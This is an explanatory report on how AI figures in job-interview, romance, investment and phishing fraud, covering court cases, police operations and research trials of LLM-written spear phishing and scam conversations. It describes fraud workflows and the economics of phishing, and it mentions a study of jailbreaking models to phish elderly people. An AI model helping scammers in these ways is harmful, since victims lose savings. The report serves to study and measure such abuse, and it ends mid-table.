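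In job interview fraud, American prosecutors have had the most success against accomplices. In July 2025 a judge in Washington sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to 102 months in prison. Companies had mailed work laptops to her home, believing their new employees lived there. Chapman kept the laptops running so that workers overseas could log in and appear to be in the United States. The Justice Department said the scheme had used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, deceived more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million. Prosecutors could prove this with the stolen identities, payroll records and the laptops in her home, without having to show that anyone had altered their face in an interview.

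In another case, an American attended the interview himself. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, of Maryland, pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud after letting someone in China do software jobs in his name. At least 13 American companies paid more than $970,000 in salary for this work. According to court papers, Vong showed one employer his real driving licence and passport during a video interview. His face was real, like those in the selfie videos that people sold in Hong Kong, so no deepfake detector would have found anything wrong.

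The stronger claims about AI come from sources other than court cases. In January 2025 the FBI warned that North Korean workers had used AI and face-swapping technology to hide their identities in video job interviews, but it did not link this to a particular defendant. The warning is consistent with the two convictions because Chapman and Vong were American helpers, while the workers who might have used face swaps were overseas, where American police could not easily arrest them or seize their computers.

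One employer has described the use of AI in detail. KnowBe4, which sells security training, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean software engineer under a stolen American identity. The applicant had used AI to alter a stock photograph for the application. KnowBe4 held four video interviews and thought that the person on the screen matched the picture. That person seems not to have used a live deepfake. The company's security staff became suspicious only when the new employee's laptop started loading malware.

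Language models may matter more to these schemes after the worker is hired. In August 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported that North Korean operators had used its model, Claude, to invent professional backgrounds, pass technical tests and do the work itself. Some seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without it. If that is right, North Korea no longer needs to spend years training each worker, and these operators are a better example than OnlyFake's customers of AI giving unskilled offenders new abilities. Anthropic could read what the operators typed, which is more direct evidence than a victim's impression, but outsiders cannot check how it identified them as North Korean. Employers and investigators could test Anthropic's account by checking the laptops that companies send to people like Chapman for code pasted in from a chatbot.

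## Romance and investment fraud with faked faces

Between October 2024 and January 2025, Hong Kong police arrested 58 people from two gangs that had allegedly used face-swap software to defraud people they met online. An employee may need to believe a fake executive's payment order for only an afternoon, but a victim of romance or investment fraud has to stay convinced for weeks or months. The fraudsters do most of the convincing by text and need a faked face mainly when the victim asks for proof.

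### From the first message to the blocked withdrawal

A typical fraud starts on a dating app or social network, where a stranger with an attractive photograph begins a conversation. Fraudsters have long stolen such photographs from real people's accounts, and a suspicious victim could sometimes find the original with an image search. A generated face can't be traced this way because it has no original. Police quoted in The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech* said the first Hong Kong gang sent AI-generated photographs soon after making contact and used them to help create a persona with an appealing job and education. Ma reports in *Hong Kong police arrest 31 over deepfakes used to scam victims* that the second gang used deepfaked images of good-looking women it had found online.

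Weeks of chat follow. Staff in the second gang worked from scripts. The Standard's *Deepfake dating crypto ring dismantled* quotes one in which the supposed woman writes that she didn't know how to sip red wine until she spent time with her bosses in the "crypto social circle". The victim learns that she is rich and how she got rich before anyone mentions money. A language model could write any amount of this chat, but a student working from a script could too.

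Many victims eventually want to see the person they are talking to. Without face-swap software, a fraudster has to claim that their camera is broken or hire someone who resembles the photographs, and refusing a video call has become a well-known warning sign. Police said the first Hong Kong gang changed its workers' faces and voices when victims asked for a call. A victim who follows the usual advice to insist on a video call may therefore trust the fraudster more after it.

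The new partner then recommends an investment. The second gang promised more than 50% interest within six months. It told victims to buy a real cryptocurrency such as Ether and transfer it to a wallet linked to a fake trading platform. The theft is complete at that point, but the platform can still show the victim false gains, which takes ordinary web programming and no AI. One group that came before the Ulsan District Court in South Korea took more than 300 million won (about $200,000) from four people by altering the screens to make their coins appear to gain value, according to Financial News (2025).

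As soon as a victim invested a large sum, the second Hong Kong gang cut off contact. Victims gradually found that they could not withdraw their money.

The number of victims a face swap adds depends on how many targets insist on a video call. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people are ready to invest and 30 of them want to see the person first. A gang without the software loses 20 of those 30, and a gang with it loses five. The software raises the number of victims from 80 to 95, or by about 19%. If all 100 insisted on a call, the same success rates would raise the number from 33 to 83. When Hong Kong police announced the arrests, they did not say how many victims had asked for a call.

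### The Hung Hom gang

According to Lo in *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men*, the first gang set up in October 2023 in a 4,000-square-foot industrial unit in Hung Hom, a district of Kowloon. A year later police arrested 27 people there and put the losses at HK$360 million (US$46 million). The victims were men from places including Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan, India and Singapore.

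The gang recruited university graduates in digital media, who helped set up the fake trading platform. It also worked with computer specialists abroad, according to *Hong Kong romance scam targets Asian men with deepfake videos, swindles $46M* (Minh Nga, 2024). The people arrested were 21 men and six women, aged 21 to 34.

The software appealed to the gang largely because its staff, who were mostly men, posed as women. If the gang had put its six women on camera instead, each could have played only characters who looked like her, and a victim's screenshot would have shown a suspect's face. With face and voice changers, any worker could take any call and stay hidden.

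Police seized luxury watches and about $25,750 in suspected proceeds, less than a thousandth of what the victims had allegedly lost. An unnamed source told the *South China Morning Post* that five of those arrested had suspected links to Sun Yee On, one of Hong Kong's largest organised crime groups. Police and unnamed sources gave reporters these details within days of the arrests, before any court had examined the evidence.

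### The Kowloon Bay gang

In January 2025 police arrested 31 people over the second gang's frauds, which had taken more than HK$34 million (US$4.4 million) from victims mainly in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. The gang had rented units in two neighbouring industrial buildings in Kowloon Bay. Senior Superintendent Fanny Kung said that using two sites spread the gang's risk, and that staff worked in two shifts to pursue victims around the clock.

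Managers attracted young people, including university students, with the slogan "making fast money". Those arrested included a Hong Kong Premier League footballer who, according to unnamed sources, had chatted with victims. Recruits received detailed notes and training on how to open fake dating accounts, and both men and women learned to pose as wealthy, independent women. Some of them had written their goals for 2025 on notice boards at the two sites, and one goal was to find a victim every day who would pay more than US$10,000. A worker who met that goal all year would have taken about US$3.7 million, most of what police say the whole gang stole.

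The Kowloon Bay staff persuaded the victims, while criminal groups overseas controlled the fake investment platforms. The Standard reported that the local gang received 40% to 50% of the takings in cryptocurrency, and that its leader changed some of this into cash to pay the members. The overseas groups' share was therefore at least half, which fits the view that persuasion is the easier part of the business, although these groups may also have supplied other things, such as scripts.

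The split also suggests that the gang stole more than HK$34 million. Its share of that sum would have been between HK$13.6 million and HK$17 million, before rent and at least a year of lavish spending. Yet police seized more than HK$10 million in cash, along with a Ferrari and many luxury goods, so some victims had probably not come forward.

Prosecutors charged five people straight away, including the alleged leader and the manager of the two sites, and nine more in February 2026. All 14 face a charge of conspiracy to defraud, and four also face money laundering charges. The laundering charges involve about HK$9.7 million, according to The Witness, a Hong Kong court-news outlet. It last reported that the case had been adjourned to 29 April 2026 so that prosecutors could arrange to move it to the District Court, which can impose at most seven years in prison. Eleven defendants were on bail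 and three were in custody.

The evidence in this case could be unusually good because police seized computers and phones from people who allegedly talked directly to the victims. The devices might show how often the staff swapped their faces. In January 2025 police described deepfake video calls as a regular stage of the fraud, but by February 2026 they said the gang had made such calls "in some cases".

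The Hung Hom gang took more than ten times as much as the other gang, though both seem to have operated for about a year with similar software and similar numbers of people. Face swaps therefore cannot explain the difference. The Hung Hom gang may have found richer victims or kept a larger share of them paying until they could pay no more, or police may have traced more of its victims.

### A voice changer in Taipei

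Prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people in September 2026 over a romance fraud that allegedly took at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million) from more than 20,000 people. They accuse a married couple, surnamed Huang and Hsu, of running it. The operation began in 2022 and was organized like a sales department, according to the prosecutors' statement in the Taipei Times article *Taipei indicts 57 over romance scam*.

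A "list team" opened dating accounts using photographs of women. When a man replied, a "new customer team" took over, told him the woman was short of her sales target, and asked him to buy fish oil or a power bank for NT$1,000 to NT$2,000 (about US$32 to US$63). Staff then discussed each buyer's details and chat records in a group chat and decided which men were worth more effort. A "cultivation team" built relationships with those men and asked them for smartphones, air purifiers and money.

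The couple employed a software engineer, who wrote a voice-changing program that could learn and imitate women's voices. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol had predicted in 2020 that software would sort victims and save on staff. In Taipei, people sorted the victims with the help of a cheap power bank, but prosecutors say the program took over some of the conversations.

The gang still sent real women on dates with victims to build trust, according to TaiwanPlus' *Prosecutors Indict 57 in AI-Powered Fake Voice Romance Scam*. A date is much stronger proof that the woman exists than a phone call, and the gang could not automate it. The voice program probably let more of the staff handle calls without replacing the women who went on dates.

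A court could learn more about AI's effect from this case than from either of the Hong Kong cases. The engineer also built a system for tracking employees' performance. If its records survive and show when each team started using the voice program, investigators could compare the same workers' takings before and after. Prosecutors say managers also used the system to identify staff who missed their targets, and punished them physically and sexually. Prosecutors have asked for at least 25 years in prison for Huang and 18 for Hsu.

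### The Korean couple and the scam compounds

South Korean authorities accuse another married couple, both in their 30s, of running a romance fraud from Cambodia. They allegedly used deepfake personas on chat apps to take 12 billion won (about $8 million) from more than 100 people between March 2024 and February 2025. Cambodian authorities detained and released them twice before South Korea sent a prosecutor to ask for their extradition, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Justice Requests Extradition of Couple*.

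The couple arrived in South Korea on 23 January 2026 with 71 other suspects (Connor, 2026, *South Korea brings home 73 scam suspects from Cambodia*). Officials said the couple might have had plastic surgery to avoid recognition. Press coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to include a verdict against them. The public accusations do not specify whether they faked live video calls or only pictures, so it is hard to say what the deepfakes contributed.

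Two members of a Cambodian romance scam ring of about the same size, which took more than 10 billion won, lost their appeals in December 2026. They had received sentences of six and a half years and three years, and one had argued for a shorter term because he had named accomplices, according to 이 (2026), in *[단독] “공범 이름 알렸다” 감형 주장했지만...100억원 로맨스스캠 조직원, 항소심서도 실형*. The report does not mention the couple or any deepfakes, so the two may have belonged to a different gang.

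Much romance fraud comes from Southeast Asian compounds where gangs hold trafficked workers, many of them recruited with false job offers. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime has estimated that scams caused worldwide losses of between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Working 12 Hours Under Armed Guard*, a Busan court heard in 2025 about a romance-scam call centre in Cambodia with a Chinese boss, where staff worked 12-hour days under armed guard. The court jailed three Koreans who had worked there. The shortest sentence, two years and four months, went to a defendant whose job had been much like that of the Kowloon Bay recruits.

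Some workers die, including Park Min-ho, a 22-year-old South Korean student whose body was found with signs of torture in Cambodia's Kampot province in August 2025. A Cambodian court later sentenced six Chinese scam operators to life in prison for his murder and for aggravated fraud, according to DVB's *Cambodia sentences 6 Chinese nationals to life in prison*.

Face swaps let scam compound bosses make anyone they have trapped, regardless of sex or age, appear on screen as the woman in the photographs.

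### Launderers in Britain, deceivers abroad

In March 2026 a British court jailed two men for laundering the proceeds of romance frauds that reportedly involved a deepfake. Henry Nimo, of Basingstoke, and James Ashong, of King's Lynn, each received 27 months. Nimo had set up a company, Henza Ltd, which did no real business and produced fake invoices. More than £120,000 from romance fraud victims passed through its accounts in 2020 and 2021. Ashong used his bank account to help hide another £30,000 and spent some of the money on designer goods. More than £77,000 went overseas.

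*Basingstoke man jailed after using deepfake technology to launder money* (McGachy, 2026) does not say that Nimo made the deepfake, although its headline gives that impression. In the case it describes, someone posing as a Danish entrepreneur approached the victim on Instagram. The fraudsters then telephoned the victim in a voice that matched the photographs they had sent. Nimo and Ashong passed money to contacts "thought to be operating from Ghana", according to *Norfolk man jailed for romance fraud scam that used AI dating profiles* (QOSHE, 2026). Neither article identifies who made the calls or reports that police caught anyone in Ghana.

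The evidence for the deepfake is also thin. The voice only had to suit an invented Dane whom the victim had never heard speak, so a man with a plausible accent could have supplied it. Good voice-changing software was much harder to obtain in 2020 and 2021, when the laundering took place.

Ghana extradited Frederick Kumi, a social media influencer, to the United States to face charges that he used AI-made identities in a romance fraud that took $8 million from older Americans, according to *뭐해?” “심심하다” 노인들 설레게 한 ‘문자’…120억 뜯었다* (2026) in the South Korean daily 서울신문. He could face up to 20 years in prison. If prosecutors have his devices, the case could provide evidence of who made the fakes and with what software, which the British case lacked.

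A faked face might matter most when fraudsters impersonate a particular person, as in a victim's story from the same summer. A Filipina domestic worker named Maria lost a year's savings after a video call with a man who looked like Sheikh Hamdan, the crown prince of Dubai. The fraudsters asked for more money for a marriage certificate and booking fees, according to 서울신문's *두바이 왕세자님이 날 사랑한대요”…홀딱 넘어가 1년치 저축 날린 필리핀 여성* (2026), which blamed a Nigerian gang. Hardly any accomplice could pass for the prince, though one could play a Danish entrepreneur. If the call took place as Maria described it, the gang could not easily have staged it without a deepfake.

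### Celebrity adverts

Fraudsters can also use a famous face without first talking to the victim, by faking a social media video in which a well-known person recommends an investment. A viewer who leaves a telephone number gets a call from a salesperson posing as a financial adviser. The rest of the fraud works much as it does after a fake romance.

In April 2025 Spain's National Police announced six arrests over a scheme of this kind, which had allegedly taken €19 million from 208 people. Police said the group had used deepfake adverts featuring well-known Spaniards. When victims tried to recover their money, the fraudsters said it was frozen and demanded payment to release it. Later, some posed as Europol officers or British lawyers, claiming to have found the money and asking for a payment to cover taxes. The adverts thus attracted the victims, and people on the telephone then obtained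 most of the payments.

A month earlier, the *Guardian* had used leaked files to describe a call centre in Tbilisi, Georgia, that took about $35 million from more than 6,000 people. Its schemes drew in customers with deepfake videos and invented news reports about celebrities, including the British consumer-finance journalist Martin Lewis. The average loss was under $6,000, compared with about €91,000 in the Spanish case, although both groups advertised similarly.

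Lewis's history with these adverts suggests that AI gave fraudsters a more persuasive version of an advert that already worked. He sued Facebook in 2018 because fraudsters were using his name and photograph in dozens of scam adverts, years before they could make a convincing video of him. By 2023 he was warning the public about a deepfake in which he appeared to promote an investment.

Advertising platforms could measure the difference better than the police, because they record how many people see and click on each advert. They could compare deepfake videos with still pictures of the same celebrity in the same month. Complaint data are much less useful for this comparison because the $632 million in AI-related investment losses for 2025 includes frauds that used AI only as bait.

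### Large frauds without AI

In some of the largest recent convictions for this kind of fraud, prosecutors described no AI. In February 2026 a federal judge in California sentenced Daren Li, a citizen of China and of St Kitts and Nevis, to 20 years in prison, the maximum. Li was not in court because he had cut off his ankle monitor in December and fled.

Li had pleaded guilty in November 2024 to conspiring to launder the proceeds of scams run from Cambodia. He admitted that victims had paid at least $73.6 million into accounts linked to him and his associates, including $59.8 million through American shell companies. According to the US Department of Justice's *Man Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, scammers won the victims' trust through messages, phone calls and dating services, then sent them to copies of real trading websites. Prosecutors had not indicted those scammers, so the court,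 as in the British case, dealt with the money and learned little about how the deception worked.

In January 2026, Jingliang Su, a Chinese national, received 46 months in prison for his part in another network run from Cambodia. The network took $36.9 million from 174 Americans, according to Willkie's *Member of a cryptocurrency scam network receives 46 months in prison* (2026). Su had pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an illegal money transmitting business.

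South Korean courts have convicted more of the people who did the deceiving. The "Lungker Company", a Chinese-led gang based in Pattaya, Thailand, allegedly took 15.1 billion won from 705 people in the first seven months of 2025. Members posed as women and offered men digital coins to watch their live broadcasts, then charged them fees to exchange the coins for cash. Other members posed as investigators or soldiers. Courts sentenced 21 members to between five and a half and 13 years in prison, according to 박 (2026), in *여성 사칭해 "라이브 방송 보라"…151억 뜯은 피싱 조직원 추가 기소*. Thailand has imprisoned the leader. The gang had taken many recruits' passports and forced them to work, and prosecutors charged some members with assaulting people who tried to leave, according to Financial News (2026).

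The table compares the cases for which both losses and victim numbers are available. It converts won at about 1,470 to the dollar.

| Case | AI described by the authorities | Victims | Average loss per victim | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su's network, Cambodia | None | 174 | About $212,000 | Su sentenced to 46 months |
| Korean couple, Cambodia | Deepfake personas | Over 100 | Up to about $82,000 | Suspects returned to South Korea |
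| Lungker Company, Thailand | None | 705 | About $15,000 | 21 members sentenced |
| Huang and Hsu, Taipei | Voice changer | Over 20,000 | About $1,400 | 57 people indicted |

Su's network had the highest average loss without any AI that prosecutors mentioned, while the Taipei gang had its own AI engineer and the lowest average loss. The averages mostly reflect what each gang asked for. Su's network sold large investments to Americans, while the Taipei gang often asked for something as small as a hair dryer. A fair test of AI would compare two gangs that sold the same investment to similar people, when only one gang could fake a video call.

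The American cases may also have involved AI that nobody recorded, since Li and Su were convicted of handling the money. The Lungker convictions are better evidence that romance fraud can work without deepfakes, because police raided the gang's offices and arrested the people who had posed as women. But the gang's main romance trick was to sell access to a supposed broadcaster, and victims who expected to watch her on a website had less reason to ask for a private video call.

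## Phishing and scam messages written by language models

Romance fraudsters persuade their victims mostly through text, and many phishing attacks consist only of text. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues predicted that AI would let criminals send tailored messages in bulk, increasing both the volume of phishing and its success rate. Researchers have since sent machine-written phishing emails to thousands of people and found that software can tailor an email for a few cents, and that tailored emails get more clicks than generic ones. It is much harder to find out whether criminals have gained as much, because security companies mostly count the emails they block, and prosecutors can convict a phisher without knowing whether a language model wrote the text.

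### Trials of automated spear phishing

Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, used a language model and information from Wikipedia to write personalised emails to more than 600 members of the British Parliament. Each email cost a fraction of a cent to generate. Hazell never sent them, so the study did not test whether a politician would have clicked.

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers, recruited through flyers and university mailing lists with the offer of a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their university and field of work and expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not tell them that the emails would imitate phishing or that their clicks would be tracked.

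The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into four groups. A control group received an ordinary spam email, which the researchers had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. The second group received an email, written by human experts, that offered research posts to students from any discipline. For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote a tailored email without human help. The fourth group received emails from the same tool after a person had checked them and corrected them where necessary.

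The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for the experts' email, 54% for the automated emails and 56% for the checked ones. Each group had only about 25 people, so 12% is three people and 54% is about 14. The true rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same click rates, but it is a journal version of this study, not a second trial.

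The experts got the same result as the AI tool, so the jump from 12% to 54% shows the value of a relevant, well-written email, whether a person or a tool writes it. The tool's advantage was its low cost of about four cents to research one target and write an email, which took the researchers about 34 minutes by hand. The tool found accurate and useful information on 88% of its targets and mistook 4% for someone else.

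*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial, with 7,741 employees of a technical university in Braunschweig, Germany. The trial was part of the university's compulsory training against phishing, and employees received a general warning a week before the first emails. The researchers' software started with only an email address and produced each tailored email for less than three cents, using models that ran on the researchers' own hardware. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote to 100 employees by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

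| Kind of email | Heiding and colleagues, 101 volunteers | Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI, checked by a person | 56% | Not tested |
| Spear phishing by a human expert | 54% | 24.2% |

In the Braunschweig trial by Czybik and colleagues, the human expert did more than twice as well as the AI, whereas the two had tied in the earlier trial by Heiding and colleagues. The expert emails were not comparable, because the experts in the earlier trial wrote one email for their whole group, while the Braunschweig researcher looked up every target. Czybik and colleagues also used smaller models than an attacker could rent online, and in a small side test ChatGPT produced better profiles than those models did.

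The researchers report that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but their comparison overstates the effect. Only employees with some information about them online received personalised emails, while most of the generic emails went to employees with none. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 employees who did have information online, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the subgroup, with an average of about 6%. Among similar people, then, personalisation raised the click rate from about 6% to 10%, which is still a substantial gain for three cents.

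More information about the target did not make the emails more effective. The employees with the longest profiles clicked on about 6% of their personalised emails, roughly the rate for generic ones, while the two groups with shorter profiles clicked on more than 12%. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and drifted off the subject, so the emails contained fewer concrete details. People with a large public presence may also be more used to messages from strangers.

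In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. They sent each person one to three emails, 268 in total, and 12 people clicked, which is 11% of the volunteers but 4.5% of the emails. The trial had no human-written emails or younger group for comparison, so it cannot show that AI made the emails more effective or that age made the volunteers more vulnerable.

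### A week of conversation

Romance fraud, unlike phishing, depends on keeping a conversation going. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether a language model could do this for a week. The researchers told volunteers they would text with two people in a study of how relationships form online, but one of the two was an AI agent built on commercial models. Both followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, though the researchers kept the conversations platonic.

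On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished the study, 46% (about ten people) installed it when the AI asked, and 18% (about four) when the human asked. The volunteers also gave the AI higher trust scores and sent it most of their messages, and one described it as a very good listener.

The result may exaggerate the AI's advantage over a real scammer. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal jobs, whereas a scam worker may have months of practice and faces punishment for missing a quota. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity tool. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending $10,000 to a trading site. But the trial does show, as five-minute tests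 could not, that a model could pass as a person for a week with people who had no reason to suspect it.

### Why a click is not a loss

After clicking a phishing link, a victim normally still has to enter a password or card number. The criminal then has to get past any one-time login code, and someone has to move the money before the bank or the victim notices. Most phishing experiments end once the recipient clicks, partly because ethics boards would not let researchers steal from participants.

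*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) measured data entry as well as clicks. Of 684 people at a large organisation who were sent AI-written emails, 12.72% (about 87) clicked and 5.12% (about 35) entered data, so more than half of those who clicked entered none. One of Heiding and Lermen's volunteers, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money to a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

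Volunteers also behave differently from people who are not expecting anything, because someone who has joined a study and told the researchers their field of work has some reason to open an email about it. In Braunschweig, the university had set its spam filter to let the researchers' emails through, though this may have mattered little, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails in the researchers' separate test. Other features of the trials push the rate down. The Braunschweig employees had been warned, and 41 of Heiding and colleagues' 101 volunteers neither clicked nor collected their gift within a week, so some of them may never have read the email.

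Because some of these biases raise a trial's click rate and others lower it, nobody can convert that rate into one for real attacks. Comparisons between groups in the same trial are more reliable. Ratings of messages are even less direct evidence of financial losses than clicks are. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), for instance, participants judged tailored messages that they knew were simulated.

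### Microsoft's 54%

In *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), Microsoft presented two click rates as an observation about real attacks, writing that "we are seeing" rates of 54% when criminals build AI into phishing, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. According to SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*, the company's *Digital Defense Report* for 2025 had already included both figures and estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

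All three numbers are the same as those Heiding and colleagues published in December 2024. They are much more likely to come from that experiment than from independent work by Microsoft. If so, the 54% describes about 14 volunteers who had signed up to receive emails, and it does not measure anything criminals did. Microsoft also calls the difference a 450% increase, but 54% is 4.5 times 12%, which is an increase of 350%, the figure Heiding and colleagues give.

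Better evidence comes from the break-ins that Microsoft's staff investigate. Microsoft (2025) reported that phishing was the way in for 8% of these cases in its 2024 financial year and 6% in 2025. Other social engineering, which it counts separately, rose from 8% to 10%. Their combined share stayed at 16% while language models were improving quickly. The figures cover only organisations that called Microsoft for help, so they don't rule out a rise in phishing against consumers. Investigators also could not identify the way in for about a fifth of the break-ins.

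The same report suggests that AI-written lures may explain a 32% rise in attacks on user accounts in the first half of 2025. But it also states that more than 97% of such attacks try to guess passwords, which does not require sending anyone a message.

### How much phishing there is

Microsoft flagged 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first three months of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flagged 8.3B Phishing Emails in Q1 as QR Codes, CAPTCHAs Rise*. Much of the phishing in recent years has come from customers of a few criminal services. The largest, Tycoon2FA, rented out fake login pages that captured passwords and one-time codes as victims typed them. Microsoft says Tycoon2FA generated tens of millions of emails a month and, at its peak, accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts the company blocked.

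In March 2026 Europol, Microsoft and other companies seized 330 web domains belonging to the phishing service Tycoon2FA. Activity linked to the service fell by 15% that month. Microsoft later said the seizure helped cause lasting declines in several phishing techniques during the second quarter. Email phishing rose sharply again at the end of the third quarter, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026).

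One service can therefore change the totals greatly, with or without AI. To test the prediction about volume, researchers would need to know how many of the blocked emails a model wrote and how many it tailored to one person. They would need the second count because a model can reword a generic email many times without making it relevant to anyone.

### What AI companies and scam workers report

Companies that run language models can sometimes see fraud as it happens. In August 2025 Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered AI tools for romance scams and advertised Claude as the model with high emotional intelligence. Two months later OpenAI reported that accounts apparently linked to scam centres in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria had used ChatGPT to translate messages and write material for fake investment firms. It also estimated that people used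 ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them.

Google's January 2025 report, which dealt mainly with hackers working for governments, found that they used its Gemini model to work faster but had not gained new abilities from it. Microsoft reached a similar view in 2026, noting that a person was usually still involved and that criminals were not leaving whole campaigns to AI.

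Anthropic and OpenAI closed the accounts they found but did not announce any arrests in the fraud operations described here. OpenAI says it has disrupted more than 40 malicious networks, as Heiding and Lermen note, but these include propaganda and spying as well as fraud. A banned scammer can open another account or switch to a model that runs on a private computer, like the one the Braunschweig researchers used. If the model runs privately, no AI company has a record of the messages.

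Scam workers' accounts suggest that they use AI routinely and that the companies see only part of this use. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from Southeast Asian scam compounds, most of them survivors of trafficking. After the researchers began asking specifically about AI in late 2024, all 34 people they interviewed mentioned using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in victims' messages to get draft replies, and used it to translate their own messages and make them sound more like a wealthy professional's.

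The researchers found contacts through charities and survivors' networks, so they cannot estimate what share of all compounds use AI. But 34 of 34 is strong evidence that the practice is common. This result also fits the suspicion that professional gangs would leave little trace on the public forums that Hughes and colleagues searched.

The same interviews suggest that language models have made scam workers more productive without replacing them. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and built trust, work that consists largely of scripted text. Fewer than 35% of the interviewees described trials of automation, such as one worker using a model to hold several chats at once. Insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than the models, though Gressel and colleagues expect that to change as prices fall. Managers reserved the last stage, in which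 the victim pays, for their most experienced workers.

### Phishing kits in court

Police have had more success against people who sell phishing kits, which are ready-made copies of a bank's or company's website with software that passes on whatever the victim types. In April 2024 police forces led by London's Metropolitan Police shut down LabHost, a subscription service that offered these kits and tools for capturing one-time codes. They arrested 37 people in Britain and abroad. A year later a judge in Manchester sentenced LabHost's creator, Zak Coyne, to eight and a half years in prison.

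In July 2025 another British court sentenced Ollie Holman, a 21-year-old student, to seven years in prison. He had designed and supplied 1,052 phishing kits that imitated 69 banks and other organisations, and given his customers technical advice. Prosecutors' public accounts of the Holman and LabHost cases describe copied web pages and stolen data but do not mention AI. Both operations began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

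Sellers of phishing tools have since begun adding AI to them. In April 2025, the security company Netcraft reported that the makers of Darcula, a kit for phishing by text message, had added generative AI that could build and translate the forms victims fill in. In September, Microsoft said that RaccoonO365, a service for stealing Microsoft passwords, had started to advertise an AI add-on meant to make attacks larger and more effective. Nigerian police later arrested a man they accused of developing RaccoonO365. The only evidence about the add-on so far is the seller's advertisement, but if the case goes to trial, the service's records might show how many customers paid for it and whether they stole more passwords than other customers did.

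Between March and June 2026, police in Hong Kong and mainland China arrested 15 people over text messages, purportedly from Hong Kong's Water Supplies Department, that sent residents to a fake payment page. According to Lam (2026), victims lost HK$16.8 million (US$2.14 million). One victim, aged 71, entered the details of two credit cards, which the fraudsters used to spend more than HK$310,000 on electronics.

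Hong Kong police recorded 1,009 phishing scams in the first five months of 2026, up 83.5% from a year earlier. Fake water bills accounted for 841 of them, and the other 168 were far fewer than the total of about 550 a year earlier. Police did not mention AI. A language model may have written the text message, but a person could easily have written it too, so the increase is not clear evidence of the surge that forecasters expected.

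### Why AI is missing from the case files

None of these prosecutions depended on who or what had written the messages. One explanation is that text carries no sign of its author. A fluent email doesn't raise the question of how it was made, as a cloned voice or swapped face does. To prove that a language model wrote it, investigators would need the sender's chat history or a confession, and a prosecutor who already has the stolen passwords gains little by looking for either.

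Another possibility is that AI has changed little, because kits had already made phishing cheap. A gang that sends the same fake water bill to a million phones writes it only once, so having a model write it saves a few minutes' work. The gang still has to pay for SIM cards, web addresses and the fake page, and find a way to turn stolen card numbers into money.

Each explanation fits a different kind of fraud. For bulk phishing, the low price of kits is the better explanation, since the sellers and their customers were stealing on a large scale before language models were widely available. For long scam conversations, the lack of traces matters more. Workers told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT every day, yet a court that tried one of them for fraud might never hear about it. The evidence is weakest for tailored phishing, which lies between the two. The trials show that criminals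 could now do it in bulk, but there are no public counts of how often they do. Chat histories on seized computers could show whether phishing gangs use models to tailor messages or only to correct spelling.

### When cheaper messages raise profits

Heiding and colleagues estimated what a phisher earns from each email by multiplying the takings from a successful fraud by the chance of a click and the chance that a click leads to money. Using an industry estimate of $136 per successful fraud, and a 2.35% chance that a click pays, they had

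136 × 0.54 × 0.0235 ≈ $1.73

per automated email, for about five cents in direct costs. At the Braunschweig click rate of 10%, the same sum gives about 32 cents, which is still well above the cost. They also estimated that building the tool would cost about $16,000 in working time, so that a phisher in a low-wage country would need a little over 10,000 targets to break even.

The 2.35% conversion rate is the weak point of the estimate. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for phishing, so they borrowed one from legitimate online marketing, where customers pay willingly. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and say that their profit estimates are therefore probably too high. To get the money, criminals need stolen accounts they can empty and mules to receive the funds.

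Suppose a gang earns $500 from each bank account it empties, after paying the money mules. It can send generic emails, have AI tailor each one, or pay people to tailor them by hand. The numbers in the table are invented, but the success rates are roughly proportional to the click rates in Braunschweig.

| | Generic | Tailored by AI | Tailored by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per email | $0.01 | $0.04 | $0.71 |
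| Usable accounts per 1,000 emails | 1 | 2.5 | 6 |
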